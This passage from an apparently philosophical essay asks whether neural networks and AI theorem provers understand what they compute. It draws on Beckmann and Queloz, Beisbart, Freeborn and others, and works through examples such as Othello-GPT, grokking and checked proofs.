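At the next level, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects things by facts that could have been otherwise, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco and opened in 1937. Experiments that alter a model's internal states suggest that it adds such facts when it reaches the name of the bridge, mostly in layers that work on one word at a time. Othello-GPT is their example of a model that also keeps track of changing facts. Beckmann and Queloz repeated an earlier analysis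 of its internal board and found that the states for neighbouring squares lie close together, so the whole arrangement resembles the real board. But they haven't shown that the network uses this arrangement, and a fainter version appears even when researchers replace the network's states with random combinations of the moves.

The highest level is principled understanding, where a model finds a rule that unifies many facts. The evidence offered for it includes grokking, in which a network suddenly starts getting new sums right. The network's internal complexity usually falls when this happens, as we would expect if one method had replaced many memorised answers.

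There is therefore less evidence for the higher levels. The bridge feature was found in a large commercial model, but the grokking results come from small networks that learned one task. The study Freeborn cites on arithmetic in larger models found that they use heuristics, not a general rule.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that a model can use quite different methods side by side, some of which involve understanding and some of which don't. If they are right, we can't say in general whether a language model understands. We would have to ask about a particular subject, and perhaps even a particular answer, because a memorised answer and a reasoned one can look the same.

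### What people understand with a network's help

In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart says that philosophers have mostly discussed AI as a tool that helps people explain things, while researchers in other fields have more often asked how much an AI system itself understands.

Whether a model understands something and whether its users do are separate questions. Someone who sets the solar crank on Kelvin's machine to zero and sees the spring tides disappear from the curve has learned something about why they occur, even though the machine may understand nothing. Conversely, a network might meet all of Freeborn's conditions while the people who use it have no idea how it works.

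Beisbart is mainly interested in whether people understand, rather than whether networks do. He considers a scientist who has trained a network and used it to predict, say, a thunderstorm, but knows little else about it. To understand why the storm occurs, she needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She also has to accept the explanation, have good reason to, and be able to draw conclusions from it.

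The scientist's first difficulty is finding an explanation. We can write out what the network does as an argument: the measurements are such and such, the weather depends on the measurements in the way the network calculates, and therefore there will be a storm. This argument might predict the storm perfectly, but it includes no law, cause or mechanism. If the network contains any of these, we could break the middle step into smaller steps that include them. But the scientist doesn't know whether it does, so she has no explanation to accept or reason with.

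Beisbart comes closest to the question of machine understanding when he discusses the network from which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation. Some of the network's internal numbers matched the gravitational forces. He says this doesn't show that the network recognised them as forces, and that only human interpretation makes them part of an explanation. He also describes the case as "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built in Newton's other laws.

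If Beisbart is right, a network can contain everything needed for an explanation without having the explanation. Freeborn could reply that recognition isn't necessary, as long as the numbers are connected to the target and the network uses them. An intermediate requirement would be that the same network, without further training, could work out how a rocket changes course when its engine pushes it sideways. It would then be treating gravity and the engine's push as the same kind of thing, which is a large part of what we mean by recognising a force.

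### What a proof shows about the prover

AI systems now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, and a computer can check some of the proofs line by line. A checked proof establishes its theorem however it was found, so we can trust the result without understanding the system that produced it. Whether the proof also shows that the system understands the mathematics depends on which account of understanding we accept.

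It is easy to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The next odd number is 2n + 1, so if the theorem is true for n, the first n + 1 odd numbers add up to n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Since it is true for n = 1, it is true for every n. A checking program can confirm each step of this proof without having anything like the concept of a square.

If understanding is a reliable ability, one proof is weak evidence of it. A prover that fails 999 times in a thousand can submit the same proof as one that never fails, because the checker rejects the failures. We would need to know how many problems the prover attempted.

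A prover that succeeds in practice can't be relying on luck or exhaustive search. Trying every string of symbols would eventually turn up a proof of any provable theorem, but with 50 symbols and a proof 200 symbols long, there are about 10³⁴⁰ strings to try. The prover must have some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones, so it probably tracks something about the mathematics, though this could still be a large collection of heuristics.

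Someone who thinks understanding means grasping what depends on what will want to know how the prover handles changes to the theorem. If we leave out the 1, as in 3 + 5 + 7 = 15, the total is always one less than a square. A person who pictures each odd number as an L-shaped border around a smaller square can see why. We could give a prover many such variations and check its answers the same way we checked the original proof. Correct answers would be much better evidence of understanding than the first proof alone.

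The account of understanding based on general principles requires us to distinguish the proof from the prover. A proof may rest on one idea or on a thousand separate cases, but that alone doesn't show how well the prover understands the subject. A system that relies on a patchwork of heuristics might happen to find the proof that rests on one idea, while a mathematician with a deep grasp of the subject might have to work through the thousand cases.

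The requirement that understanding be connected to the world is harder to apply to mathematics, because nobody has seen or touched a number. If people can understand numbers anyway, it is unclear what a mathematician has that a prover trained on text lacks. If understanding has to be conscious, a checked proof is not evidence of it, because the same proof would pass whether or not its author was conscious.

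Mathematicians can also be left with a theorem that they know is true but can't explain. This happened with the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The 1976 proof used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued that nobody could survey such a proof. Paul Teller replied that people could survey it with the computer's help. Beisbart discusses a similar reply about networks, and objects that the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together. People usually want to understand things for themselves, so they may keep looking for a better proof after an AI system finds the first one.

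### How the four positions change the verdict

Someone who accepts the no-miracles argument can take a long record of new proofs or predictions as evidence of accurate internal states. That evidence is enough for much of what Freeborn requires, but not for explanation by general principles, because patchworks can succeed too. Claiming only that the network contains quasi-representations also won't satisfy anyone who thinks understanding requires meaning, since a quasi-representation needn't be about anything.

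Structural realists would say that a successful network grasps relations at most. That would be an incomplete understanding of proteins if they have a nature beyond their relations, but it may be a complete understanding of mathematics, because many philosophers think the number 3 is nothing more than its place among the other numbers. A structural realist could therefore credit a theorem prover with a more complete understanding than AlphaFold 2, even if the two were equally successful.

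People who think that success shows only a useful fit can still accept that machines understand. As Beisbart summarises de Regt's account, a good explanation has to be consistent, agree with what we observe, and rest on a theory that is intelligible to the person who uses it. None of this requires the theory to be true of things we can't observe. De Regt calls a theory intelligible if we can see its consequences without exact calculation. It is hard to say what that would mean for a network, because calculating is all it does.

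On Sullivan's view, we should withhold judgement until independent evidence connects a model to its target. The checker provides very strong evidence that a theorem is correct, probably stronger than any laboratory could provide about a protein. But it provides no evidence about how the prover reached the result, so we would still have to look inside the prover or test it on altered versions of the theorem.
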